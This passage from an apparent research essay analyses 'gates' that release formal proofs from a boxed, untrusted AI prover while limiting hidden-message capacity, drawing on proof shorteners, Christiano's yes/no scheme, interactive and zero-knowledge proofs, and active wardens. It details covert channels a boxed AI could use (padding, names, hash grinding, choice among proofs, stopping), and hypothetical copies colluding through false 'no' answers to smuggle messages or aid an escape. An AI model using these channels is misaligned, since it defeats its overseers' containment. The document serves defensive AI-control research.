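These figures are upper limits, because the prover can use only lists that prove the theorem, and most lists of five facts won't. But if two facts are enough, the prover can pad the list with any three others, and it could send about 50 bits this way if the gate released the list. The gate should therefore shorten the list as Sledgehammer does, by testing whether fewer facts are enough. The shortlist is safe only if a trusted person or program draws it up from the statement of the theorem, without help from the prover.

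If the trusted prover needs no hint, the untrusted one can't leak anything, but it also wasn't needed for that theorem. Trusted provers can often handle routine results alone. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey, reports that tools like Sledgehammer could re-prove 44.5 per cent of the standard library of the proof assistant Coq, and up to 70 per cent of the theorems in some Isabelle tests. A gate can try the trusted prover first and ask the untrusted one for a hint only if that fails.

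However, library theorems are often small steps beyond earlier ones, and people would want a boxed AI for harder problems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) calls Sledgehammer's performance "far from satisfactory" on proofs about systems software, though Sledgehammer helps once another program has broken a goal into simpler ones. A boxed AI could do that by supplying intermediate statements for the trusted prover to connect. If there were 100 gaps to fill and the AI picked three facts from a shortlist of 64 as hints for each, the hints could carry about 1,535 bits in total, and the AI's choice of intermediate statements could carry more.

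Another way to help the trusted prover is to specify which values to substitute for the variables in each fact. In one geometry problem from Bartl and colleagues, Metis timed out after one second when given four facts, but it finished in 50 milliseconds once it had the right points to substitute. In Isabelle, these values come from a longer run of Metis, so the external provers get no extra choice. If a boxed AI supplied the values, it could hide a message in them, since a value can be a 100-digit number.

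Sledgehammer would need changes before a gate could use it. It stops its provers after a set time and picks the fastest method that works, and Bartl and colleagues note that their results are not entirely reproducible. A gate should try methods in a fixed order and limit the number of steps each may take, so that anyone can rerun it and get the same proof.

### Proof shorteners

AI-written proofs are often far longer than necessary, and several groups have built programs to shorten them. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) first runs a simple tool that deletes steps with no effect. A language model then proposes 64 rewritten versions, Lean discards the invalid ones, and the shortest valid proof goes into the next round. Six such rounds, followed by two with 1,024 proposals each, shortened proofs from the competition benchmark miniF2F by 87 per cent on average, and those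 from the harder PutnamBench by 57 per cent.

*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives an off-the-shelf language model a database of 9,237 rewriting strategies and gets similar or better results. It reports reductions of over 70 per cent on competition problems and over 20 per cent on research projects.

Shortening a proof this way doesn't necessarily make it safer. Gu and colleagues' measure of length ignores comments and doesn't penalise long names, so a proof could become 87 per cent shorter by this measure and still have a page of hidden text in its names.

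The larger problem is that the language model also makes choices. A theorem may have dozens of proofs of about the same length, and Lean compares only those the model supplies. If people have no more reason to trust the model than the prover, the gate has two possible sources of hidden messages. The model may find proofs that the prover can't, and if it is a copy of the prover, the two may also share a code. A fixed random seed would make the model's output repeatable, but its training would still determine which short proofs it favours.

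The model also reads the prover's text, which could contain instructions to the model. A gate that uses such a shortener should therefore put the proof into standard form both before and after the model shortens it. The second pass removes the model's choices of names and order, but not its choice of argument.

Proof shorteners that don't use a language model avoid some of these problems. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a tool that uses two conventional provers, Vampire and Twee, to find short proofs about equations. On 117 problems whose first proofs had at least 15 steps, it shortened the proofs by 56.7 per cent on average, and one of them from 151 steps to 10. The tool works from the statement of the problem, so an untrusted prover would have no influence on the result. It can't help with theorems that are too hard for conventional provers.

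### What readers lose

People need helpful names and a clear structure to follow a proof, but a program can use the theorem without them. Aryal found that 74 per cent of the intermediate claims within mathlib's proofs are used in only one later step. These claims organise the argument but don't shorten the proof, and unfolding removes them.

A proof that a trusted prover has rebuilt from a list of facts can be even less informative. It shows which facts matter but often not how they fit together. Bartl and colleagues describe an ordering with a lowest and a highest element. If the lowest is not below the highest, then any two elements are equal. Sledgehammer proves this from two simple facts, but a reader given only those facts still has to work out why the result follows. The argument became easy to follow only after Bartl and colleagues added the values that Metis substituted.

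Removing material doesn't always make a proof harder to read. Gu and colleagues mention an AI-written proof of an olympiad problem that is 4,357 lines long, 16 times the length of the informal version, and few readers would object to a shorter one. But *ImProver 2* (2026), a paper on another system for improving proofs, cautions that measures such as length don't establish what library maintainers would prefer.

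A trusted program can restore some of the lost readability by dividing the standard form into lemmas of a convenient size and naming each lemma after what it states. A trusted language model could also write an explanation in English. If these programs are deterministic and see only the standard form, their additions, however long, reveal nothing more about the prover's choices than the standard form does. The programs can't recover the prover's reasons for trying this approach or the other approaches it tried without success. A mathematician might find that information more useful than the proof, but it was in the comments, which the gate deletes in its first step.

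## Allowing only one acceptable proof

If a gate accepts only one proof of a theorem, the prover can either deliver that proof or stay silent. The recipient can see only two outputs, so the capacity is one bit, however long the proof is. A number like 8,051 has only one factorisation into primes, but most theorems have several proofs even in standard form, so the gate needs a rule for choosing one.

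An obvious rule is to accept only the shortest proof or, if several are equally short, the one that comes first alphabetically. If every proof is a string of 0s and 1s, exactly one proof of each provable theorem qualifies. The rule therefore fixes the names, the order of lemmas and the proof route.

The rule is hard to enforce because the checker can confirm that a string is a valid proof but not that it is the first one. There are about 10³⁰ strings of fewer than 100 bits, and real proofs are far longer. A gate that could search all the earlier strings would make the prover unnecessary, because it would find the proof itself.

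### Spelling out a proof with yes-or-no questions

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) proposed a way around this. Christiano imagined the AI as a genie in a bottle that hates its owner but cares most about whether the owner frees or destroys it. The owner can summon as many genies as necessary. Similarly, the AI's keepers start a fresh copy of the prover for every question and reward or punish that copy afterwards.

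Each copy may send the gate a proof. The gate checks the proof, discards it, and reports only whether it met the conditions in the question. The gate might accept proofs for ten minutes and always report exactly ten minutes after it starts, so that a copy can't signal through timing.

The gate first asks for a proof that is one bit long, then two bits, and so on until a copy delivers one. It then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0, and uses each answer to extend the known beginning by one bit. Suppose the prover can find three proofs of a theorem, which read 0101, 0111 and 11010:

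| What the gate asks for | Report | What the gate concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of length 1, then 2, then 3 | No, three times | The proof is longer |
| A proof of length 4 | Yes | The length is 4 |
| One that begins with 0 | Yes | It begins with 0 |
| One that begins with 00 | No | It begins with 01 |
| One that begins with 010 | Yes | It begins with 010 |
| The string 0100 | No | The proof is 0101 |

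This takes eight questions for four bits, which matches Christiano's estimate of two questions per bit. A proof of 8,000 bytes would take about 128,000 questions. Asked one after another, at ten minutes each, they would take nearly two and a half years.

A copy can't get the gate to report "yes" without a valid proof, so it can lie only by withholding a proof it could have delivered. If no copy does this, the result depends on which proofs the prover can find, not on what it would like to tell anyone. In the discussion under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the commenter jimrandomh explained that the checker already prevents false answers, and that the procedure is meant to take away every freedom the prover has apart from being correct.

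The result is the shortest proof the prover can find, which may not be the shortest that exists. Christiano admitted that this makes it very hard to define what it means for the AI to have no influence. He also warned that the procedure can't make a dangerous kind of answer safe. For instance, if almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity, a cure that nobody had hand-picked would probably do so too.

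### Random constraints

Christiano also outlined a much faster version, which he estimated would need about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. It finds the length by repeated halving. The gate first asks for a proof of at most half a trillion bits, then for one of at most a quarter or three-quarters of a trillion, depending on the report, and so on. Since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, 40 questions are enough to find the length.

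The gate then uses random constraints to reduce the number of acceptable proofs. To make a constraint, it can pick a random set of positions in the file and toss a coin to decide whether the number of 1s there must be even or odd. A proof has a one-in-two chance of passing each constraint. Ten constraints let through one proof in 1,024 on average, so about one of 1,000 proofs remains.

The number of proofs is unknown, so the gate also has to search for the right number of constraints. It requests proofs that satisfy the first 10 constraints on a list, or the first 20, from fresh copies and narrows the number down by halving the range, which takes about 40 more questions. A last copy then sends a proof that satisfies all the chosen constraints, and the gate releases it.

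The released proof is random rather than the alphabetically first. Eighty yes-or-no reports can distinguish at most 2⁸⁰ proofs, and there may be far more, so most of the information has to come from the last copy's message. That message is safe only if exactly one proof is left for the last copy to send.

Even if one proof remains on average, a particular case may have none or several. If ten constraints treated each of the 1,000 proofs independently, they would leave exactly one a little over a third of the time, none about as often, and two or more about a quarter of the time. Adding constraints one by one doesn't solve this. When two proofs are left, the next constraint removes one of them half the time, neither a quarter of the time, and both a quarter of the time. If the search keeps adding constraints until the number changes, it therefore goes from two proofs to none a third of the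 time. If the gate then removes the last constraint, the prover can choose between two proofs and send one bit.

The gate can test whether more than one proof satisfies the constraints by requesting two different ones from another copy of the AI. If it receives them, it draws new constraints. If it doesn't, concluding that there is only one such proof still requires assuming that the copy would have delivered a pair if it could.

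The method comes from Valiant and Vazirani's 1986 paper, *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*. They showed that knowing in advance that a problem has at most one solution doesn't make finding a solution much easier for algorithms that can use randomness, because random constraints can turn a problem with many solutions into a problem with one.

Valiant and Vazirani had no prover to ask how many constraints to use. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 17*, explains that one can guess the number instead, and that for a problem with n unknown bits this leaves exactly one solution with probability at least 1/(8n). For a proof of 64,000 bits, that guarantees only a 1 in 512,000 chance. Repeated attempts don't help much, because it is hard to tell which one worked. Valiant and Vazirani also proved that deciding whether a problem has exactly one solution is hard.

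A better method is unlikely to exist. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011) proved in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?* that an efficient procedure can isolate one solution more than two-thirds of the time only if reasonably small circuits can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such circuits exist. If the constraints don't depend on the problem, the success rate is at most roughly proportional to 1/n. Christiano's gate might do better only because the prover helps it, so the gate has to be able to rely on the prover's answers.

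The gate also has to remove padding, by putting each proof into standard form, before it applies the constraints. Suppose each of the 1,000 proofs has room for 20 bits of padding that the prover can set freely. That makes about a billion possible files, and ten constraints leave about a million. Each proof has about 1,024 padded versions that pass, so the prover can still choose any of the 1,000. More constraints could reduce the million files to one, but proofs with more room for padding would be much more likely to be the one left. The slower procedure avoids most of this problem, since the shortest proof has no room for padding.

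### Copies that coordinate

Both versions fail if copies of the prover coordinate false "no" answers. In the example with three proofs, suppose the copies all aim to send 0111 to the outside world because it carries a message. When the gate requests a proof that begins with 010, the copy that receives the request withholds 0101. The gate concludes that the proof begins with 011 and ends up with 0111. If the copy asked for a proof of length 4 had withheld both 0101 and 0111, the gate would have ended up with 11010.

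The copies can therefore steer the gate to any proof they can find, and one false "no" may be enough. If they can find 1,000 proofs, the gate has 1,000 possible outputs plus silence, which is nearly 10 bits. This is the same capacity as if the gate had let the prover choose openly, except that some copy must accept a punishment when the prover uses it.

The faster version has the same weakness. If copies withhold their proofs whenever there are more than four constraints, the gate ends up imposing only four. About 62 of the 1,000 proofs satisfy all four, so the last copy can send about 6 bits by choosing among them.

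Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the discussion that the copies could coordinate without any contact, because each could work out that the others were in a similar situation and predict what they would do. He referred to timeless decision theory, which holds roughly that an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested a plan that the copies could all arrive at separately, which was to deliver the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message to humanity and answer "no" to everything else.

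Christiano replied that the copies would have no reason to follow such a plan. A copy that gives a false "no" brings the worst possible outcome on itself, and nothing the other copies do later can make up for it. He was even willing to let the copies talk to one another, because he thought the scheme didn't depend on keeping them from coordinating. Each copy would do best by being honest, whatever the others did.

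Vladimir Nesov asked why the keepers couldn't simply ask for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano answered that they can't punish a lie they can't detect, and they have no way to check an AI's claim that its proof is the shortest it could find. In his procedure, the reward depends only on whether a valid proof arrived, which the gate can observe.

This reply works if the AI puts its own reward strictly above everything else, as jimrandomh pointed out, and if the keepers commit to finishing the procedure whatever they expect the copies to do. Christiano's example was an AI that wants someone to press its reward button before anyone presses its punishment button. If the AI instead wants as many reward presses as possible, a copy might accept punishment now in the hope that an AI it helps to escape will press the reward button many times later.

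Copies with different goals could also benefit from a joint plan. The commenter nshepperd imagined one copy with the goal of making paperclips, another with the goal of making staples, and so on. Together they could smuggle out a proof that leads people to build an AI that pursues a compromise among their goals. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if the copies valued such a compromise more than their own reward.

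He first added a note to the post calling the incentives the "sticking point". Showing that the scheme was safe would require proving that a rational agent in the copy's position would deliver its proof, and nobody knew how to prove statements like that. For example, an AI that wants its reward button pressed might refrain from pressing it because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if it holds back.

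Around 2012, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether Christiano still believed in the scheme. Wei Dai worried that the copies might commit to cooperating before any of them had found a proof, when none knew whether it would win or lose. Christiano answered, "This scheme doesn't work," and added the same verdict to the post.

An early commitment could appeal to the copies because, if the procedure takes 128,000 questions and the plan needs one false "no", a copy that doesn't yet know its question has a 1-in-128,000 chance of being the one that suffers. Once it hears the question, it may find that it is that copy. Whether it should then keep a bargain it would have welcomed earlier is an unsolved question in decision theory. An AI with the strict priorities that jimrandomh described would refuse even a tiny risk of punishment, so it would never join the plan. But the keepers could rely on this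 only if they knew their AI had those priorities, and they put it in a box because they don't trust its goals.

### Proving that no earlier proof exists

The gate wouldn't need to rely on incentives if the prover had to show that no shorter proof exists, as a commenter called Oscar_Cunningham suggested in 2010. The prover would submit this second proof along with its proof of the theorem. The gate would check both and release only the proof of the theorem. If the second proof also showed that no proof of the same length comes earlier alphabetically, only one proof of the theorem would be acceptable, and the copies couldn't change it by coordinating.

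Christiano doubted that any AI could meet this demand. He thought that a hundred smart people working for a hundred years could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but very much doubted that they could show their proof was the shortest. They would have to rule out every shorter string as a proof, and Christiano suspected that there is usually no argument for this that a checker would have time to read.

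Work on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", supports his doubts. Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues (2000) showed in *Minimum Propositional Proof Length Is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate* that no efficient algorithm can always find a proof within a fixed factor of the shortest length, such as twice or a hundred times, unless P = NP. That equality would mean that every problem with easily checkable solutions is also easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe. The result covers almost all natural proof systems for propositional logic, whether one counts symbols or steps.

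Alekhnovich and colleagues start from the puzzle of finding the smallest number of inputs that must be switched on to make the output of a circuit of "and" and "or" gates true. For "(a and b) or c", the answer is one, because c is enough. For large circuits, even a rough answer is hard to find. They turn each circuit into a set of statements that contradict one another, designed so that a proof of the contradiction has to derive some of the inputs, and each input takes m steps to derive. If the puzzle's answer is 5, the shortest proof therefore takes about 5 × m steps, so anyone who could find nearly shortest proofs could also solve the puzzle.

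The theorem also holds for someone who already has a proof and only wants to shorten it. A prover that has solved the problem and now has to satisfy the gate is in this position. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the obstacle, because the theorem applies to every efficient algorithm, including any that an AI might invent. But the theorem concerns the worst cases, so the shortest proof may still be easy to find for some theorems.

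### Interactive proofs as a gate

A conversation can sometimes establish a fact that has no known short written proof. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover with a lot of computing power tries to prove a claim to a verifier that has little. The verifier asks a series of questions, some based on random numbers, and then accepts or rejects the claim.

Through such conversations, a fast verifier can settle exactly the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. This theorem is called IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems the verifier can settle and PSPACE is the class the computer can solve.

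Deciding whether a given proof is the first one is a problem in PSPACE. A computer could go through all the earlier strings in order, checking each one and erasing it before moving on to the next. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would need little memory. A sufficiently powerful prover can therefore convince a fast verifier that no earlier proof exists.

The verifier's randomness is essential. If the prover could predict all the questions, it could write down the whole conversation in advance. The verifier could then read the transcript as an ordinary written proof, so the conversation would add nothing.

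To show that there are no earlier proofs, the prover can claim that the number of earlier valid proofs is zero. The verifier can't count them, but mathematicians know how to write this number as a sum of values of a polynomial, with a variable for each bit of the string and for each step of the check. The conversation then works roughly as follows:

1. The prover sends a short formula which, it claims, shows how the total depends on the first variable.
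2. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 48,213, and asks the prover to justify the formula's value at that number. No bit can be 48,213, but the polynomial still has a value there.
4. They repeat this for the next variable until every variable has a number. The verifier can then work out the polynomial's value itself and compare.

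If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a false formula to pass the check in step 2. Two different formulas of degree 10 (with no power higher than the tenth) agree at 10 points at most. If the verifier picks a number at random from a billion, the false formula has at most a 1-in-100-million chance of matching the true one there. If they don't match, the prover has to defend another false value in the next round, and the verifier's own calculation exposes it at the end.

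A gate could repair Christiano's question-by-question procedure by requiring an interactive proof for every "no". Every "yes" already comes with a proof that the checker can verify. To steer the gate from 0101 to 0111, a copy would have to convince the verifier that no proof begins with 010. That claim is false, so the copy would almost certainly fail, even if it were willing to accept the punishment. The gate would release either the first proof or nothing, however well the copies coordinated.

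The gate would have to keep the conversation secret, because the prover's messages could carry information. It would also have to hide its random numbers until it used them, and report at a fixed time. People would have to trust the verifier program as well as the checker. The prover could also still refuse to take part, and recipients would learn something from the refusal.

The main unknown is how much work the prover would have to do. The theorem guarantees that the prover can compute its replies with limited memory, but it puts no useful limit on how long that takes. The obvious way to compute the first formula is to add up a term for every possible string, and there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. A prover might have an argument that no earlier proof exists and still be unable to carry out the conversation. Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. For example,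 *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) presents efficient protocols for algorithms that use binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store logical formulas.

The repaired procedure is also stricter than Christiano's. His gate would have accepted the shortest proof the prover could find, but an interactive proof works only for the shortest proof that exists. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 10,000 lines, but there was a 9,999-line proof it couldn't find, the repaired procedure would release nothing.

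## What cryptography learned about proofs without hidden messages

An interactive proof can convince a verifier of a fact without giving the verifier a written proof to keep. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the verifier learns nothing except that the fact is true. For example, suppose two large graphs (networks of numbered points) are public, and the prover wants to show that they are isomorphic, meaning that some renumbering turns the first into the second. The prover knows such a renumbering but keeps it secret. The prover renumbers the first graph at random and sends the verifier the result. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two original graphs and asks for a renumbering that turns it into the copy. A prover who knows the secret can answer for either graph. If the graphs aren't isomorphic, a bluffer can answer for at most one, so the chance of passing thirty rounds is about one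 in a billion. The verifier never gets both answers about the same copy, and a single answer is a random renumbering that the verifier could have generated alone.

This protects an honest prover's secret from a curious verifier. It doesn't stop a dishonest prover from sending messages, and it even makes sending them easier, because the method requires the prover to make random choices. A graph with 20 points and no symmetries has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ scrambled copies, so the choice of copy can carry up to 61 bits, and thirty rounds can carry over 1,800. A boxed AI could choose its copies to spell out a message, and every verifier would still accept the proof.

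A dishonest prover can even leak the secret itself. *Fair-Zero Knowledge* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) describes a prover that encrypts its secret, publishes the result, and adds an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains the secret. This still meets the usual definition of zero-knowledge because honest verifiers can't read the encrypted text, but an accomplice who received the key beforehand can decrypt it.

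They give the example of an auctioneer who sells prints of the same etching one after another. The bidders encrypt their bids, and the auctioneer proves in zero knowledge who won each print. A crooked auctioneer could make the first 20 bits of a proof match the first 20 bits of the winning bid, giving a friend an advantage in the next sale.

### Five hundred words in a passport check

Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio (1987), in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, found this problem in a scheme for electronic passports. The issuing country publishes a large number n, the product of two secret primes. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by n. Each passport holds a secret number whose square, m, is public. In each round, the passport picks a random number s and sends its square, t. The border officer's machine replies with a random bit. Depending on the bit,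 the passport answers with s or with s times its secret. The machine squares the answer and checks that the result is t or t × m, respectively.

A reader of an early draft suggested building a truly random source into the passport, so that nobody could choose s. Desmedt and his co-authors replied that this would make things worse. Nobody can look inside a tamper-proof device, so a country that sponsors terrorism could load it with prepared numbers. Each t would then be part of an encrypted message to agents listening in at the border, without the traveller's knowledge. The researchers estimate that each check can smuggle out 500 words if n has 200 digits and the check takes 30 rounds. Thirty 200-digit numbers hold about 20,000 bits, or 500 words at 40 bits each. The answers don't add to this, because the passport has no free choice left when it answers. The country could even give the border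 police a list of all the t values in advance, as a friendly gesture, and the police would still not see the message.

A trusted random number generator wouldn't close the channel either. A traveller could hide a chip on the surface of the passport, and the chip could pass on a random number only if a certain bit matched the next bit of a message. The chip would discard about half the numbers, and each of the rest would carry one bit. A boxed AI could do the same if it were able to discard numbers that didn't fit its message. The randomness therefore has to enter after the AI's last choice, or the AI has to commit to it before it knows what it wants to say.

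### Forcing every message

One remedy is to leave the prover only one acceptable message at each step. Zero-knowledge proofs need randomness, so Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, move all of it into a first phase. In their example of poker without a trusted dealer, two players could cheat by telling each other about their hands, but messages hidden in the first phase are useless because nobody has any cards yet. Once play begins, players broadcast everything. They can still choose what to bet, but only one message is acceptable for each bet, and honest players stop the game if they see a different one.

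A prover could also become predictable by calculating all its "random" numbers from one short seed, but a verifier couldn't tell whether it was using the seed or making fresh choices. *Fair-Zero Knowledge* solves this with a type of proof in which the prover publishes a key in the first phase. After that, verifiers accept exactly one proof for each secret that makes a statement true.

Anyone who knows the private key that matches the published key can read the secret out of the proof. If the prover chose both keys alone, it could share the private one with an accomplice in advance. Lepinski and colleagues therefore have each verifier give the prover a random string in a sealed envelope, and the private key depends on all of these strings. If at least one verifier is honest, no accomplice can work out the private key. Encryption can't replace the envelopes, because the prover would have to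 pick the encryption key and might already have given it away. A private telephone line wouldn't work either, because the prover could use a similar line to pass on what it had heard.

The protocol in *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) uses no envelopes. The prover and the verifier each publish one message in advance. The prover's message contains *commitments* to its random numbers. Nobody else can read a committed number, and the prover can't change it later. When the statement arrives, the prover has to use the committed numbers and prove that it did. An observer who only reads the messages can then detect any deviation.

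This method works if at least one of the two parties was honest in the first phase. For example, a government computer might publish its commitments before malware infects it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that if both parties were dishonest from the start, the method can work only for problems that a computer could solve efficiently.

A gate could play the honest party for a boxed AI, but messages hidden in the first phase would be a bigger problem than they are in poker. An AI may have its hidden message ready before anyone gives it a theorem, while poker players have nothing to tell each other before the deal. The gate can't simply withhold the AI's first protocol message, because observers need it to check the rest.

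Forcing the messages also leaves the prover free to choose among several secrets. Lepinski and colleagues illustrate this with the puzzle of colouring a graph in three colours so that neighbouring points differ. Swapping the colours turns one solution into six, so the prover has six acceptable proofs and can send 2.6 bits by choosing among them. When the statement is "this theorem has a proof", the secret is the proof. An AI that knows eight proofs of the theorem can therefore produce eight acceptable messages, even though none of them shows the proof openly.

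### Drowning the signal

A gate can also let the prover choose freely and then add enough randomness to hide the choice. Desmedt and colleagues propose an *active warden*, who changes messages in transit instead of only reading them. In the passport scheme, the warden picks a random number r, multiplies t by r², and later multiplies the traveller's answer by r. The new answer still fits the new t, so the officer's check succeeds, but the original t never reaches the officer or any eavesdropper.

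The same step works for graphs. Suppose the first public graph is four towns along a road, in the order 1–2–3–4, and the second is the road 2–4–1–3. (A real proof would need much larger graphs, since anyone can match up four towns.) The gate secretly picks a random renumbering of its own, for example 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→1, and applies it to everything the prover sends:

| Message | From the prover | After the gate's renumbering |
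|---|---|---|
| Scrambled copy | 3–1–4–2 | 4–2–1–3 |
| Answer about the first graph | 1→3, 2→1, 3→4, 4→2 | 1→4, 2→2, 3→1, 4→3 |
| Answer about the second graph | 1→4, 2→3, 3→2, 4→1 | 1→1, 2→4, 3→3, 4→2 |

The recipient asks for only one of the two answers. If the request is for the first, the recipient can check that 1→4, 2→2, 3→1, 4→3 turns 1–2–3–4 into 4–2–1–3. The gate can do all of this without the prover's secret.

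The gate can renumber four towns in 24 ways, and each way turns the prover's answer, whatever it is, into a different final answer. The gate picks one way uniformly at random, so the recipient is equally likely to see any of the 24 final answers. The copy reveals nothing more, because the recipient could work it out from the question and the final answer. The prover's choices therefore don't affect the probabilities of what the recipient sees, so these messages leak zero bits.

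In the passport scheme, the officer's machine could also signal to the traveller by sending an encrypted message disguised as questions. The warden prevents this by randomly flipping some of the questions and adjusting the answers to fit. A gate that draws the questions itself wouldn't need this step.

The warden has to be trustworthy, since a dishonest one could help the traveller or add messages of its own. Desmedt and his co-authors suggest an agency of the country the traveller is visiting as the warden. The traveller's own country might also want a warden, to stop its citizens from secretly asking for asylum through their passports. In that case, the two wardens can process the messages in turn.

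Alwen, shelat and Visconti (2008), in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, reduce how much depends on the warden. They had in mind US radio frequency auctions, where bidders had found ways to signal to one another. In their design, a mediator passes on all messages and re-randomises them. If the mediator is corrupt, the bidders can collude, but the protocol still provides the usual privacy and correctness. Similarly, people have to trust a gate's rewriting program only to stop hidden messages from getting out, not to ensure that the theorem is true.

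The subliminal-free proofs that Burmester and others published in 1999 also rely on an active warden. More recent work uses the term *reverse firewall*. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe it as a device between a computer and the outside world that cleans incoming and outgoing messages in case someone has tampered with the computer. A gate around a boxed AI likewise sits between the AI and the outside world.

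### Stopping as a signal

None of these methods can force a party to continue. If a traveller gives a wrong answer, Desmedt's warden stops the check and arrests her. She can therefore send the officer one bit by choosing whether to answer correctly, "but the price is high!" The penalty may not deter an AI, especially if it can send the bit by doing nothing.

Stopping can also carry more than one bit, because the recipient may see when it happened. In a protocol with 30 rounds, a party can stop in any round or finish, so there are 31 possible outcomes, which can carry nearly 5 bits. Cryptographers usually allow for this in their definition of security. They call a protocol secure if it gives cheaters no more opportunities than an ideal version run by a trusted party. *Collusion-Free Protocols* lets players quit even in the ideal version. Alwen and colleagues point out that this overlooks the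 timing, so in their ideal version a player who quits also sends a number that stands for the round. They mention two stricter approaches. One assumes that nobody quits. The other ends the protocol for everyone when one party quits, and no other protocol is run afterwards.

The definition in *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* also permits this signal, though less obviously. The sender receives a random bit and tries to pass it to the receiver. The pair wins if the receiver names the bit and the observer accepts the messages, and the protocol is secure if they can't win noticeably more than half the time. Suppose the sender finishes the protocol for 0 and stops early for 1. The receiver then always knows the bit. But the observer accepts only the runs that finish, so the pair wins exactly half the time, and the protocol still counts as secure.

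Signals outside the protocol remain possible as well. Lepinski and colleagues mention players who wink, cough or carefully time their messages.

The warden at the border never learns the traveller's secret, so the traveller has to take part in every round of the protocol. A boxed AI, however, can give the gate its whole proof before the protocol starts. The gate can then run the protocol alone, with its own random numbers, so the AI can't stop partway through. The AI can still convey only one bit, by delivering a proof or failing to deliver one. The section on refusals covers what an AI could do with that bit.

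### Certifying a Lean proof without showing it

Such a gate first checks the AI's proof, then produces a zero-knowledge proof, or *certificate*, of the statement "there is a p that the Lean checker accepts as a proof of this theorem". Anyone can verify the certificate without seeing p. If it reveals nothing else about p, the AI can send at most one bit. A simple "yes" from the gate has the same capacity, but a certificate can also convince people who don't trust the operator, such as a competitor or a foreign government.

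Programs that make such certificates exist, but they are slow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a report on a student project at MIT, describe two. They built on zkPi, a 2024 project at Stanford whose developers designed a special circuit by hand for checking proofs in a subset of Lean. Their own macroLean instead takes the existing Lean checker nanoda and runs it, with small changes, on a simulated computer that certifies that it ran a program correctly. They tried it on three very simple theorems:

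| Theorem | Ordinary check in Lean | Making the certificate | Verifying the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If not-not-not-A, then not-A | 1.2 milliseconds | 909 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 milliseconds | 1,144 seconds | 0.27 seconds |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 milliseconds | 957 seconds | 0.28 seconds |

Each certificate is about 4 kilobytes, but it takes 15 to 19 minutes to make, and verifying it takes roughly 100 to 250 times as long as checking the original proof. Most of the time making it is spent on a final step that shortens the certificate and hides the proof. Without that step, the same theorems took between 12 and 120 seconds. The final step takes the same time for a longer proof, but the earlier steps take longer, and Wang and colleagues expect the earlier steps to eventually take up most of the time. They saw no obstacle to larger theorems except speed.

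Their other program, microLean, uses a much simpler language and can't accept ordinary Lean proofs. It made certificates for the three theorems in 3 to 67 seconds but failed on a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational.

The developers of *Ix*, another platform for Lean, make a much larger claim. They say that a certificate of about 1 kilobyte could cover any Lean program, even all of mathlib, and be verified in less than a tenth of a second. That would be convenient for recipients, but in the MIT tests, making certificates was the slow part.

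A designer would have to change macroLean before using it in a gate, because its certificates come with public information about the proof. One item is a hash of the file containing the proof, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably whenever the file changes. An AI could make small changes to its proof until the hash began with the bits it wanted to send, which would take about a million attempts for 20 bits. Another item is the number of definitions, axioms and theorems in the file, which could carry 10 bits if the AI could add up to 1,023 unused lemmas.

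Neither item would matter much to a company that wants to prove its software correct without revealing how it works, a use Wang and colleagues suggest. For a boxed AI, the gate could leave out the count and mix a random number of its own into the file before computing the hash.

Certificates also add software that must be free of bugs. Wang and colleagues report that Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and used them to make a valid certificate for an even better algorithm, which it didn't have.

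A hidden proof also makes mistakes harder to correct. If someone finds a bug in nanoda, people who have a published proof can run it through another checker, but people who have only a certificate can't. The gate should therefore run several independent checkers before it issues a certificate, and its keepers should store the proof so they can recheck it later.

### Why a gate can't re-randomise the proof itself

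It would be simpler if a gate could treat a Lean proof like the scrambled graph and release a random variation of it. Recipients would then have a proof to read, and the randomness would hide the AI's choice. This works for the graphs because renumbering can turn any scrambled copy into any other, and the gate can renumber a copy without knowing the secret. The squares in the passport scheme have a similar structure, since multiplying two squares gives another square.

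Some parts of a formal proof have this structure too. A gate can replace all the names with random ones, or put independent lemmas in a random order, and the proof stays valid. But rewriting the proof in a standard form removes the same choices more simply, and anyone can repeat the rewriting to confirm the result.

Proof routes don't have this structure. No general operation turns a proof by induction into one that writes the sum backwards, the way renumbering turns one copy of a graph into another. If the gate receives a proof of "7 is prime or 8 is even" that shows 7 is prime, it can produce the other version only by proving that 8 is even. That is easy here, but for a hard theorem, finding a second route may be as difficult as finding the first.

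The gate could ask the AI for many proofs and release one at random, but the AI would choose which proofs to send. If it sent a hundred versions of the same route, the gate would release that route every time.

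## Releasing only a yes or no

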